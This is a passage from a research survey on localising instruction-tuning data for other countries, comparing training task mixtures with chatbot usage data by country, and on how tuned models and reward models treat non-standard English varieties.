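| Holiday | Thanksgiving, under its Spanish name | Christmas Eve |
| Units | 12 pounds, 325°F | 5.5 kg, 160°C |
| Law | Wine at 21 | Wine at 18 |
| Advice | Tell your aunt directly | Depends on the editor |

A literal translation changes only the first row. The name, holiday and units are foreign to a Mexican reader, but the statement about wine is false in Mexico. Correcting the legal age isn't enough, because Sofía is 20 and can buy the wine herself, so the whole instruction should be removed. The advice is the hardest part to adapt, because many Mexicans would speak frankly to an aunt and many wouldn't. The literal translation needs no correction for a Spanish speaker in Texas.

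*GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026) provides an example, although it adapts a test for AI agents rather than training data. Machine translation into Korean left US highways and imperial units in a question about returning bottles during a road trip. Reviewers replaced the routes and units, switched to a Korean recycling scheme, and changed the date to one when that scheme's rewards were available. The paper acknowledges that the literal version could suit an expatriate.

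Some of this work is easy to automate. After testing a pipeline on maths problems, *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025) recommends starting with names and currencies, where there is little ambiguity. That would cover the name Emily but not the reference to her aunt. Partial adaptation can also produce odd mixtures, as the title of *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) suggests. The paper audits translated maths problems and records whether each food, sport or name is kept, localised, made more general, changed or dropped.

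For *MIDB* (2025), reviewers corrected several machine-translated versions of Alpaca and localised 52.7% of the pairs. Localisation included replacing literal phrases with local expressions, so the figure isn't the share of pairs with foreign cultural content. It still suggests that many pairs needed more than translation.

### CIDAR: localising by hand

Alyafeai, Almubarak and colleagues (2024) give the clearest account of such editing in *CIDAR*, an Arabic dataset of 10,000 pairs. They had ChatGPT translate 9,109 pairs from AlpaGasus, a filtered subset of Alpaca, then added 891 questions and answers about the Arabic language from a website. About 12 reviewers went through every pair, fixing the Arabic and replacing Western content with content from the Arab region. For example, John Smith might become Ali Khalid.

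The reviewers changed 5,871 of the translated pairs, or 64.5%. They edited 4,879 answers and 3,202 prompts, so in 2,669 pairs they changed only the answer. One reason they edited more answers is that a small change to a prompt can require a new answer. If a reviewer replaces an American state in a question about tourist sights, every sight in the answer has to change. As with MIDB, the totals combine language errors with cultural ones, so they don't show how much of Alpaca was too Western.

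Counts of names and places isolate the cultural content better. In the translated AlpaGasus, the most frequent locations were the United States and New York, and John was among the top names. Most Arab countries had only about ten mentions each. Sudan had many more, but only because the Arabic term for "peanut" literally means "Sudanese bean" and Alpaca contains many recipes. After the review, Yemen and Egypt were the most frequent locations, and Muhammad was the most frequent name.

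Alyafeai and colleagues then trained two copies of AceGPT-7B, a LLaMA model adapted to Arabic, one on CIDAR and one on the translated AlpaGasus. They also ran AceGPT's official chat version, which its developers had tuned on 363,155 instructions. All three models answered the same Arabic prompts, with one output per prompt and no cherry-picking.

| Request in Arabic | Model tuned on translated AlpaGasus | Model tuned on CIDAR |
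|---|---|---|
| A name for a perfume brand | "Scentiments" | Al-Aseel ("the authentic") |
| A head covering | Hats, caps, a shawl or a helmet | A shemagh, the Arab headscarf |
| A typeface for writing on a wall | Myriad Pro | Thuluth, a style of Arabic calligraphy |
| A popular drink | Coffee | Hibiscus tea |
| Condolences for a friend whose father has died | Regret and an offer of help | Prayers for the father and an Islamic formula |

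This is good evidence that localising the data changes a model's defaults, since both models started from the same base and differed only in their instruction data. The official chat version had a far larger training set but gave less local answers than the CIDAR model, so quantity alone didn't solve the problem. But Alyafeai and colleagues chose the prompts and published only a handful of answers, with no score. The CIDAR data also had the extra language questions and corrected grammar, so localisation wasn't the only difference. Some of the contrasts are also debatable, since coffee isn't foreign to Arabs.

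The localised answers also had problems. When asked how to renew an identity card, the CIDAR model described a visit to an office in Saudi Arabia, which would not help a Moroccan. Localisation by a dozen people can replace an American default with a Saudi or Yemeni one, and Alyafeai and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers tended to favour the countries where they were born or lived. When asked how "our language" arose, the CIDAR model correctly took this to mean Arabic, while the other model discussed human speech in general. But the CIDAR model dated Arabic to the seventh century, which is centuries too late.

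### Giving the generator a national persona

Editing by hand is slow, so developers have tried instead to vary the generator's output by describing an imaginary user in the prompt, as Tülu 3 does. NVIDIA has gone further with *Nemotron-Personas*, a collection of synthetic people who match national statistics. It covers ten countries, none of them in Africa or the Arab world. There are 21 million personas for India, 6 million each for the United States, Japan, Brazil and France, and smaller or similar numbers for Korea, El Salvador, Singapore, Vietnam and Belgium.

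*Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how NVIDIA generates personas. A program draws scores for five personality traits, then picks an age, occupation, home and so on in combinations that match census and other official data. A language model uses this profile to write a cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies, and finally short descriptions of the person as a patient, a traveller or a cook. The model is instructed to avoid stereotypes and to convey heritage through practices and traditions instead of naming it.

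Official data can correct the number of elderly farmers in a dataset, but details such as what an elderly farmer cooks come from a language model. NVIDIA (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for the Singapore personas. This step could bring back the American default or replace it with a stereotype of Singapore.

*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports testing about a million personas from six open models on more than 500 questions. The answers were substantially biased, and the model-written parts of the personas made the bias worse. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, one type of persona produced a nationwide sweep for the Democrats, who lost the actual election. *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) examined a million records, apparently from NVIDIA's Korean set, and found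 the same few patterns of media use repeatedly. Older personas in particular mostly watched content. Older Koreans may well do so in real life, so the pattern suggests narrowing but doesn't prove error.

There is less evidence that national personas make a chatbot's answers more local. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports that the Japanese company NTT DATA used the Japan personas to expand 450 legal examples into more than 138,000, after which its model's accuracy rose from 15.3% to 79.3%. That gain was on legal questions, and it doesn't show what the personas added beyond the extra data. NVIDIA also used the personas for a Japanese model that topped a leaderboard, but that result has the same limitation. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) notes a lack of evidence that changing the nationality and language in an English-centred prompt is enough to produce valid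 clinical conversations.

NVIDIA has relied heavily on the American personas to train its own Nemotron models. The personas supplied the simulated users in training data for tool use, and *NeMo Data Designer* also lists them as a source for general chat and safety data. They probably made the simulated users more varied in age, job and temperament, but those users all lived in the United States.

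## Training tasks compared with how people in different countries use chatbots

NVIDIA's simulated users all lived in the United States. But over half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* (2026). These users may need different answers than Americans do, and may also bring different tasks. Researchers can check this by comparing the tasks in training data with records of what people ask chatbots, although those records also leave out many people.

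### What research datasets overlooked

An early study, *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), compared 94,145 samples of English conversations from ShareGPT with 2,911 English research datasets from Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models. Its lead author, Siru Ouyang, is not the Ouyang who led the InstructGPT paper.

GPT-4 labelled each sample by naming the subject, summarising the request in one sentence and then naming the task. It could make up its own labels, so the researchers showed it three earlier examples each time to keep the labels consistent. It still produced 13,783 task types, which the researchers merged using rules, text similarity and manual checks. For example, "recipe suggestions" and "cooking tips" became one task. Three graduate students checked 100 samples and found no label that was completely wrong.

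Question answering and text classification made up more than two-thirds of the research datasets, and over 80% of the datasets drew on Wikipedia or news. ShareGPT users, by contrast, nearly always wanted the model to write something. Writing help accounted for 21.3% of requests and coding help for 19.9%. Siru Ouyang and colleagues also identified six less common tasks that researchers had mostly neglected: analysis (7.3%), evaluation (4%), discussion (3.8%), advice (3%), planning (2.7%) and design (2.5%). One request for advice came from someone whose father called them names and had threatened to throw them out. Training a model only to classify reviews and answer questions about Wikipedia articles gives it no examples of how to reply to such a request.

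This comparison counts each dataset once, whatever its size, and doesn't compare countries. It also covers research datasets rather than an instruction mixture, though FLAN and Super-NaturalInstructions repackaged many similar datasets for instruction tuning.

Newer mixtures contain far more open-ended requests, partly because developers added real conversations, but they also contain a lot of maths and code. Tülu 3's sources include about 334,000 maths prompts and 142,000 coding prompts, together 50.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since some of its WildChat conversations are also about programming.

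### What people ask ChatGPT for

Most recent studies of chatbot use take their categories from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by economists at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. A language model assigns each message one of about two dozen labels, such as translation or tutoring, and the researchers group the labels into seven topics. OpenAI now regularly publishes similar figures as Signals, based on a million messages a month from adults with individual accounts. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers the October 2026 release, and Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) adds the figures for seeking information.

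| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help (coding, maths and data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Everything else, including self-expression | 7.6% | 16.9% |

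These shares depend a good deal on how researchers draw the sample. Chatterji and colleagues put seeking information at 24% of use in mid-2025, while Signals gives 18.3% for June 2025, although both used the same classifier instructions. Chatterji and colleagues sampled only one message from each conversation, which gives long conversations less weight and may account for the gap. Search Engine Journal found no explanation in the release. A difference of nearly six percentage points for the same product is a good reason to be careful when comparing countries across studies.

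### Differences between countries

ChatGPT use looks fairly similar across countries when messages are sorted into OpenAI's broad topics. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), its first country-by-country release, highlights images and other media, which made up 7.8% of messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. In June 2026, 35% of messages from individual Brazilian accounts were about work, compared with 30% globally, according to Exame's *ChatGPT expande operação no Brasil e mira empresas para crescer* (2026). Writing made up 39% of the Brazilian work messages, practical guidance 22% and media 16%. In France, writing made up 34.8% of work messages in September, close to the global 32.6%, according to Clubic's *Ce que les Français demandent vraiment à ChatGPT au travail* (2026).

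OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Indian users ask about coding at nearly three times the global median rate, and about education and learning at nearly twice the global median. Of their non-work messages, a little over 35% ask for practical guidance, roughly 20% seek information, and nearly as many involve writing.

The most detailed independent evidence comes from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has the same title as the OpenAI paper. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to upload their entire ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. GPT-5-mini sorted the conversations into OpenAI's topics. Separately, a program grouped similar conversations within each country without preset categories, and language models then named the groups.

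When sorted by OpenAI's topics, chatbot use in the four countries combined was similar to use in the rest of the world, with 28.8% practical guidance, 22.0% seeking information, 21.5% writing and 8.5% technical help. The groups the program found were much more local.

| Country | Share of conversations that were personal, not work or coursework | Some of the largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| India | 61.5% | Health (8.0%), earning money online (5.7%) |
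| Brazil | 63.7% | Health (9.2%), self-reflection (5.5%) |
| Nigeria | 55.0% | Current affairs (7.0%) |
| Pakistan | 55.4% | Urdu–English translation (7.2%), earning money online (5.9%) |

Religious questions were also prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan, but not in India or Brazil. In OpenAI's scheme, questions about symptoms and religious practice can both count as practical guidance, so a broad topic can have the same share in two countries but contain very different questions.

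Some of these differences probably reflect who took part. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited through Clickworker, a site for small paid online jobs, which may explain why many participants asked how to earn money online. The Indian participants were 77% male with a median age of 25, whereas the Brazilian participants were 55% female with a median age of 32. Only 18.5% of the Indian conversations were about work, compared with the 35% of messages that OpenAI reports for India. The two studies had different users, one counted conversations while the other counted messages, and only Roy Chowdhury and Garimella put coursework in its own category.

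The choice of product affects the mix of tasks even more. Anthropic's country report on India found that software accounted for 45.2% of the tasks people there brought to Claude in November 2025, compared with 42.1% in Vietnam and 39.2% in Egypt. Programming made up 7.6% of ChatGPT conversations among Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian participants. Both figures can be right because programmers are much more likely to choose Claude. An earlier Anthropic report found that Brazilians used Claude for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average, but software engineering was still by far the most common use in almost every country.

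A third source is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which published users' countries along with their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from a later, larger release of the dataset. Most were about work, which the paper defined to include academic tasks. The most common specific task was translation. Australia is mainly English-speaking, but its many migrants and foreign students may explain this result. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) sorted WildChat by language instead, and found that searching for information was the main use in Dutch, Portuguese and Russian, while "support" was the main use in German, English and Japanese. People came to WildChat for free access to OpenAI's models, so neither analysis describes typical users.

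### Measuring the mismatch

A simple measure of how far a training mixture is from a country's use is the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

where p_i is the share of task i in the training data and q_i is its share in the country's use. The distance is 0 when all the shares match and 1, or 100 percentage points, when the two have no tasks in common. It equals the share of training examples that a developer would have to move from one task to another to match the country's use.

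The following illustrative calculation uses an invented training mixture, because no published mixture uses the same categories as the country studies. The usage figures are from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, for broad themes that combine several of their groups.

| Theme | Invented training mixture | India | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5% | 10.1% | 17.3% |
| Finance and earning money | 5% | 17.7% | 11.6% |
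| Everything else | 90% | 72.2% | 71.1% |

For India, the absolute differences are 5.1, 12.7 and 17.8, which add up to 35.6, so the distance is half that sum, or 17.8 points. For Brazil, they are 12.3, 6.6 and 18.9, and the distance is 18.9 points. The mixture is about equally far from both countries, but a developer would mostly add finance tasks to match India and health tasks to match Brazil. India and Brazil are only 7.2 points apart, so a mixture that matched India exactly would also be much closer to Brazil than the invented mixture is.

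The result depends heavily on the categories. If health and finance were counted as a single theme, its share would be 27.8% in India and 28.9% in Brazil, and the distance between the countries would fall from 7.2 points to 1.1. Brazil's extra health questions would cancel out India's extra finance questions. Merging categories can never increase the distance, so a small distance on broad topics is weak evidence that people in two countries want the same things.

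A rough distance can be calculated for Tülu 3 if tasks are split into only two categories, technical and everything else. The distance is then the difference between the technical shares. Tülu 3 (50.7%) is 46.1 points from worldwide ChatGPT use in September 2026 (4.6%), far more than the distance between India and Brazil, but only 5.5 points from Claude use in India (45.2%). The technical categories don't match exactly, but the contrast is too large for that to explain it. By this measure, Tülu 3 suits Indian Claude users quite well but is a poor fit for ordinary ChatGPT users anywhere.

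### How a mismatch could affect answers

A model may get enough training on a rare task from a large English mixture, but it is more likely to get too little in languages with little data. A task that makes up 1% of a million prompts has 10,000 examples, as many as some of the best human-written datasets once had in total. If Tülu 2's 71 Bengali samples were spread evenly over 20 tasks, each task would have only three or four.

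A more serious problem is that a training set can cover the right tasks but have answers that rely on another country's institutions. One Nigerian in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study had paid a large sum to an online seller who then stopped replying, and asked what to do. A training set might contain hundreds of questions about online fraud, with answers that recommend disputing the charge with a credit card company and reporting the seller to the US Federal Trade Commission. Those answers would cover the task but still be poor advice for this user. Questions that depend on local institutions are common. Ma and colleagues found that conversations about Australia often involved its laws, regulators, schools and public services, and in France legal and regulatory advice made up 4.2% of work messages in the third quarter of 2026, more than programming, at 2.8%.

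Benchmarks can make both problems worse. A developer who compares several mixtures will usually keep the one that scores best, so if the benchmarks mostly cover classification and factual questions, the mixture will drift towards those tasks whatever people ask for. Benchmarks may also test emotional support and practical tasks separately, while users combine them. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, one researcher read 400 conversations, 100 from each of four countries, in which a classifier had detected mostly self-expression. Nearly all of them also contained a request. A user in India, for example, described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that benchmarks that separate the two, and test them only in English, miss what these users typically do.

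These mechanisms are plausible, but their effects haven't been measured. None of these usage studies involved training a model, so they can't show that matching the training mixture to a country's use improves results there. To test this fairly, researchers could train copies of one base model on mixtures of the same size, one with India's task shares and one with Brazil's, and have people in both countries rate the answers to their own questions. The CIDAR experiment did not test this, because its reviewers mostly kept Alpaca's tasks, but its more local answers suggest that developers can achieve a good deal without changing the task mix.

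### Whether developers should copy the logs

Even if matching worked, usage logs might be the wrong target. People tend to use chatbots for what chatbots already do well, so the logs reflect what is on offer as well as what people need. A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose the share of task i in the logs is

u_i = n_i q_i / Σ_j n_j q_j

where n_i is how often people need help with the task and q_i is the chance that they find the chatbot good enough to use for it. If people need help equally often with writing emails and with filling in local tax forms, but q is 0.9 for emails and 0.3 for tax forms, emails will make up 75% of the logs for these two tasks. A developer who copied those shares would give tax forms a quarter of the examples, although they account for half the need and are the task on which the model most needs to improve.

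There is good evidence that the available features and products affect what people use chatbots for. The share of ChatGPT messages about images and other media more than quadrupled between July 2024 and September 2026, and it rose after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. Among businesses that build on Claude, Anthropic found that a model's capabilities seemed to matter more than its cost. The drop in technical help on ChatGPT may also be partly due to programmers using Codex, OpenAI's separate coding agent, instead.

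But supply can't easily explain all the differences between countries, because people in India, Nigeria and Brazil were using the same product. Health was a leading topic in India and Brazil, which seems to reflect need, since Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that the countries they studied have far fewer doctors per person than rich ones. However, quality varies by language, so a Nigerian who writes in English and a Pakistani who writes in Urdu may in effect be using different products. A developer could get closer to n_i by asking people what they had wanted help with but given up on, which logs don't record.

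Early adopters are also a poor guide to later users. In OpenAI's February 2026 report, people aged 18 to 24 sent just under half of Indian ChatGPT messages, compared with about a third worldwide. Use changes as other people join. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the global topic shares in Signals moved by 21.6 points of total variation distance, so a mixture of training tasks that matched use perfectly in 2024 would be a bad match now. Those topics differ from the themes in the India and Brazil calculation, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

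Chatbot usage data leaves some people out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts, Codex and countries where OpenAI does not operate. Those countries include China and Russia, even though users from both were among the largest groups on WildChat, so people there clearly want to use chatbots. Donated ChatGPT histories omit anyone who mainly uses Google's Gemini or an assistant inside WhatsApp. In a country where most people use AI through WhatsApp, even complete ChatGPT logs could be quite unrepresentative.

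The strongest reason to doubt that task shares matter much is that skills transfer between tasks. When Wei and colleagues left one type of task out of FLAN's training, the tuned model still generally did better on that type than the untuned one. Developers also include maths and code partly because they expect practice at step-by-step reasoning to help with other tasks. If they are right, the 46-point gap between Tülu 3 and ordinary ChatGPT use may do little harm, and training on maths may even help a model answer someone planning a wedding in Lagos.

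Transfer helps much less with local facts. A model trained to give clear advice about online fraud can apply the same structure to a Nigerian's question, but it can't work out from American examples which Nigerian agency takes complaints. That fact has to come from somewhere else, most likely the pretraining data.

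## Non-standard English in instruction tuning

Tuned models tend to serve speakers of non-standard varieties of English worse than they serve people who write standard American English. A Nigerian, for example, may use Nigerian English or Nigerian Pidgin to ask a chatbot which agency takes complaints about fraud. Varieties like these have consistent grammars of their own. In African American English, which more than 30 million people speak, "he be working" describes a habit and "ain't nobody" is an ordinary negative.

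A model can serve users of non-standard English worse by giving them more wrong answers, adopting a condescending tone, falling back on stereotypes about them, or replying in standard English. Evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. Some users don't mind a reply in standard English, and some prefer it.

### Where the preference for standard English comes from

Developers rarely publish rules about dialect, so the effect of their writing guidelines on it must mostly be inferred. OpenAssistant asked for polite and concise replies, and the reviewers of Super-NaturalInstructions checked that an average speaker could follow the wording. Neither rule bans non-standard English, but contractors paid to write good answers will probably use the English taught in school.

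The effect of grammar and quality filters is also largely inferred. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, cite earlier research in which toxicity classifiers were more likely to label African American tweets as offensive. A developer who cleaned a dataset with such a classifier would delete too much African American English, but that finding doesn't show what any instruction dataset has lost. Mire and colleagues also ran a dialect classifier over common preference datasets and found African American English underrepresented. They couldn't tell whether filters had removed it or nobody had written it.

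The evidence about model-written answers is better. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 replied in something close to standard American English almost regardless of how the user wrote. OpenAI's models also wrote the answers in WildChat and ShareGPT, so a Jamaican user's message in those datasets is probably paired with an answer in standard English. SFT usually masks the prompt, so a model trained on such a pair is trained to write only the standard English answer. No experiment has isolated this effect, but it follows fairly directly from the training objective.

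Researchers have tested reward models and found that many score dialect lower. It is less clear whether human raters do the same when they compare chatbot answers. Mire and colleagues suggest that some raters may wrongly perceive African American English as obscene, but they tested reward models, not raters.

### Guessing a secret word

The best evidence on how instruction tuning affects dialects comes from Ryan and colleagues, who tested models before and after each stage of training. They used MD3, a collection of transcribed conversations in which pairs of American, Indian or Nigerian English speakers play a guessing game. One player describes a secret word without using certain words, and the other tries to guess it. One American player described "Steve Jobs" as a company head on the level of Bill Gates whose phones carry a bitten fruit.

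Ryan and colleagues kept only the games that the human players had won and cut each transcript just before the correct guess. The model read the transcript and a short description of the game, then had to name the secret word. An answer counted as correct if it contained the secret word and none of the forbidden ones. All the main models had about 7 billion parameters and came from the Llama 2 and Mistral families.

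Each base model did almost equally badly in all three varieties, with Llama 2 scoring about 5% and Mistral about 8%. Instruction tuning improved the results in every variety, but most in American English. The table gives the gains in percentage points for two models that other developers built from Mistral.

| Speakers | Mistral SFT | OpenChat 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| American | +29.3 | +36.3 |
| Nigerian | +20.3 | +27.9 |
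| Indian | +15.2 | +20.3 |

Preference tuning added little. It significantly improved results on American English from Mistral SFT to Zephyr, but the changes from OpenChat to Starling were not significant. Across the models, the largest gap between English varieties grew from about 1 point before any post-training to 17.1 points afterwards.

Much of the final gap could have existed before SFT but been hidden because the base models could hardly play the game. Suppose that accuracy is the share of games a model plays properly, multiplied by the share of those in which it works out the word. If SFT improves only the first share, any existing difference in comprehension will become more visible. OpenChat ended up at roughly 44% for Americans and 28% for Indians. The same ratio at Mistral's starting accuracy of 8% would give a gap of about 3 points, not far from the 1 point or so that Ryan and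 colleagues measured.

The conversations differed in content as well as dialect, because each pair of players chose its own clues. A later dataset, M-MD3, partly addresses this by adding versions of the American and Indian conversations that researchers rewrote into or out of dialect. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) summarizes the M-MD3 results as still showing consistent gaps against Indian English.

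The pattern isn't universal, however. Ryan and colleagues also tested Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI that had gone through SFT but not preference tuning. It gained 7.4 points on Indian English, 4.0 on American and 2.4 on Nigerian. So tuning can help Indian speakers more than Americans, although nobody has explained why it did so here.

### Solving problems in African American English

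For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 coding, maths, logic and planning problems in the dialect. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that no essential information had changed. In the resulting benchmark, ReDial, each problem has the same correct answer in both versions.

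Average accuracy across all the models fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. The table shows some of the stronger models of the time, without special prompting.

| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% |

GPT-4o's average is misleading because roughly 80% of its total drop comes from the planning problems, which made up about a fifth of the benchmark. Its accuracy on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2% in dialect. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think step by step, its planning score in dialect rose to 66.2%, and its overall gap shrank from 11.6 points to 4.3. The model evidently understood much more of the dialect than its direct answers suggested.

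Some errors seem closely related to instruction tuning. When a request began "you gon' write a python function", GPT-4o treated the words as a general statement rather than an instruction about what to name the function. A model tuned mostly on requests in standard English may be worse at recognising requests in other forms, though this is an inference from one example.

To test whether any unfamiliar text would cause the same trouble, Lin and colleagues added typos to the standard English problems until the model assigned them as low a probability as the African American English versions. The two larger models in this test still did better on the misspelled problems than on the African American English versions. Asking models to rephrase the question in standard English first raised scores but did not close the gap, and it made the answers longer and so more expensive.

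o1's small gap suggests that reasoning training helps. These models are now old, and current ones are much stronger. There is little room for a gap on problems that a model nearly always solves, so testing whether one remains would require harder problems.

### What ChatGPT wrote back

Fleisig and colleagues studied how correct answers can still be unpleasant to read, using real letters, social media posts and text messages in ten varieties of English. They chose ten distinctive features of each variety, such as the missing article in the Kenyan "All I wish you is happy stay", and sent GPT-3.5 about 50 messages per variety. Two reviewers then counted these features in the messages and the replies.

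| Variety of the message | Features in the replies, as a share of those in the messages |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish | 4% |
| African American, Scottish, Singaporean | 3% each |
| Jamaican | 2% |

The contrast is partly due to the feature lists. Many of the features chosen for standard American English, such as the "-s" in "that helps", appear in almost any standard text, so a model can produce them without imitating anyone. But even distinctively British spelling, which appeared in 45% of British users' messages, appeared in only about 5% of the replies.

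In a second study, speakers of each variety rated replies on five-point scales. They rated GPT-3.5's replies to the eight non-standard varieties as 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning, 15% more condescending and 9% worse at understanding the message than its replies to the two standard varieties. These problems did not always occur together. For example, replies to African American English were more condescending than those to standard English, but not more stereotyping. Speakers also rated replies to non-standard varieties as about 10% more respectful, perhaps because some readers associate standard English with respect.

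The ratings are valuable because they come from speakers of the varieties, but are hard to compare precisely. Different people rated each variety, and at most two rated each reply. Most raters also lived in Europe or North America, and a Kenyan in London may react differently from one in Nairobi.

Newer open models also favour standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) audits six tuned models from 2024 and 2025, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3. The researchers used a Gemini model to rewrite 17,479 tweets from African American English into standard English, then split each version into a beginning and an ending. After a beginning in African American English, all six models gave the standard ending a higher probability than the original ending.

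When the researchers instead asked the models to choose the better ending, the results were more mixed. Phi-4 chose the standard ending 59.9% of the time after a dialect beginning, while DeepSeek-R1 was close to 50%. Gemma 3 chose the dialect ending 63.4% of the time, but only 42.9% of the time on a separate set of test pairs, so this apparent exception may not be robust.

### Reward models

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al.) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The study used rules to convert both prompts and answers into African American English. The models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often on the converted text, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

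Some of the mistakes concerned safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal higher. When the rules changed the prompt to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN. Training a chatbot with this reward model could make it less safe for people who write in dialect, although a single pair isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

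Mire and colleagues then paired dialect prompts with either a dialect or a standard answer. All 17 models scored the standard answer higher. The difference, measured as Cohen's d (the average difference divided by its standard deviation), ranged from 0.34 to 0.85, which is moderate to large. In effect, a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer African American English in standard English.

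The results for human-written text were much less clear. On 2,365 pairs that people had written or translated, six models significantly preferred standard English, nine preferred African American English and two had no significant preference. These texts had no prompts and were mostly tweets, which reward models rarely receive. But the difference may also mean that the models were partly penalising awkward conversions, since speakers had rated part of the conversion method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness.

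This bias in reward models may still have had little effect, because both candidate answers in most preference data are probably in standard English. That could be one reason preference tuning changed so little in Ryan and colleagues' experiment.

### Judgements about the speaker

Models can also assign higher probabilities to unflattering descriptions of someone based on dialect alone. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, tested this by adapting an old method from linguistics in which listeners judge recordings of the same content in different dialects. The prompts put a tweet, such as one that began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", or a standard English version of it, into a sentence like "a person who says … tends to be". The study then compared the probabilities the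 model assigned to possible next words.

For a word x, the comparison comes down to

q(x) = log P(x | dialect text) − log P(x | standard text)

If q is 0, the dialect makes no difference. If it is 0.18, the word is about 20% more likely after the dialect version, because e^0.18 is about 1.2.

All 12 models that Hofmann and colleagues tested, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with negative traits. On average, these associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. The models also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant convicted of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7%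 and 22.8% of cases, respectively. The tasks are artificial, as Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge, but they show that dialect can change a model's decision.

The same models were much more positive when asked openly about African Americans. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to see what human feedback had contributed. Post-training made the traits the model openly attributed to the group more favourable, raising their score from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, but the traits it associated with the dialect stayed around −1.1. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the prejudice against the dialect to pretraining text and point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would correct it.

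Two studies from 2026 found similar associations in newer models, with some complications. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate tweets on 12 traits. All three rated tweets in African American English as less articulate and less sophisticated than versions in standard English. The differences generally grew when a model saw both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. This matters for uses such as ranking job applicants, where a model compares people directly.

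Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. The two results may be compatible, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, whereas Kondapally and colleagues named a variety of English, and safety training may cover mentions of groups much better than mentions of dialects. When the models rated each tweet separately, however, naming the dialect reduced the bias for two of the three models.

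*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) extended the method to Nigeria. It gave ten open models 260 statements in four varieties and measured the probability they assigned to words that might describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate. African American English and Nigerian Pidgin both raised the probability of negative words, while standard Nigerian English lowered it. Pidgin and standard Nigerian English are both spoken in Nigeria, so prejudice against Nigerians can't be the whole explanation. The prestige of each variety seems to matter too.

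The effects were small (d = 0.18 for African American English and 0.12 for Pidgin) and only modestly larger than those from a control comparing people who liked red with people who liked blue. Pidgin also made "loud" and "quiet" more likely by nearly the same amount, which looks more like a reaction to unfamiliar text than a stereotype. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two Nigerian speakers checked them.

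Most of the models named in the 2026 papers date from 2024 or 2025. *DialectLLM* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, and found that they struggled to identify and write varieties such as Nigerian and Philippine English. There is good evidence that these problems persisted after GPT-4, but it doesn't establish how large they are in the flagship models of late 2026.

### Training on dialect

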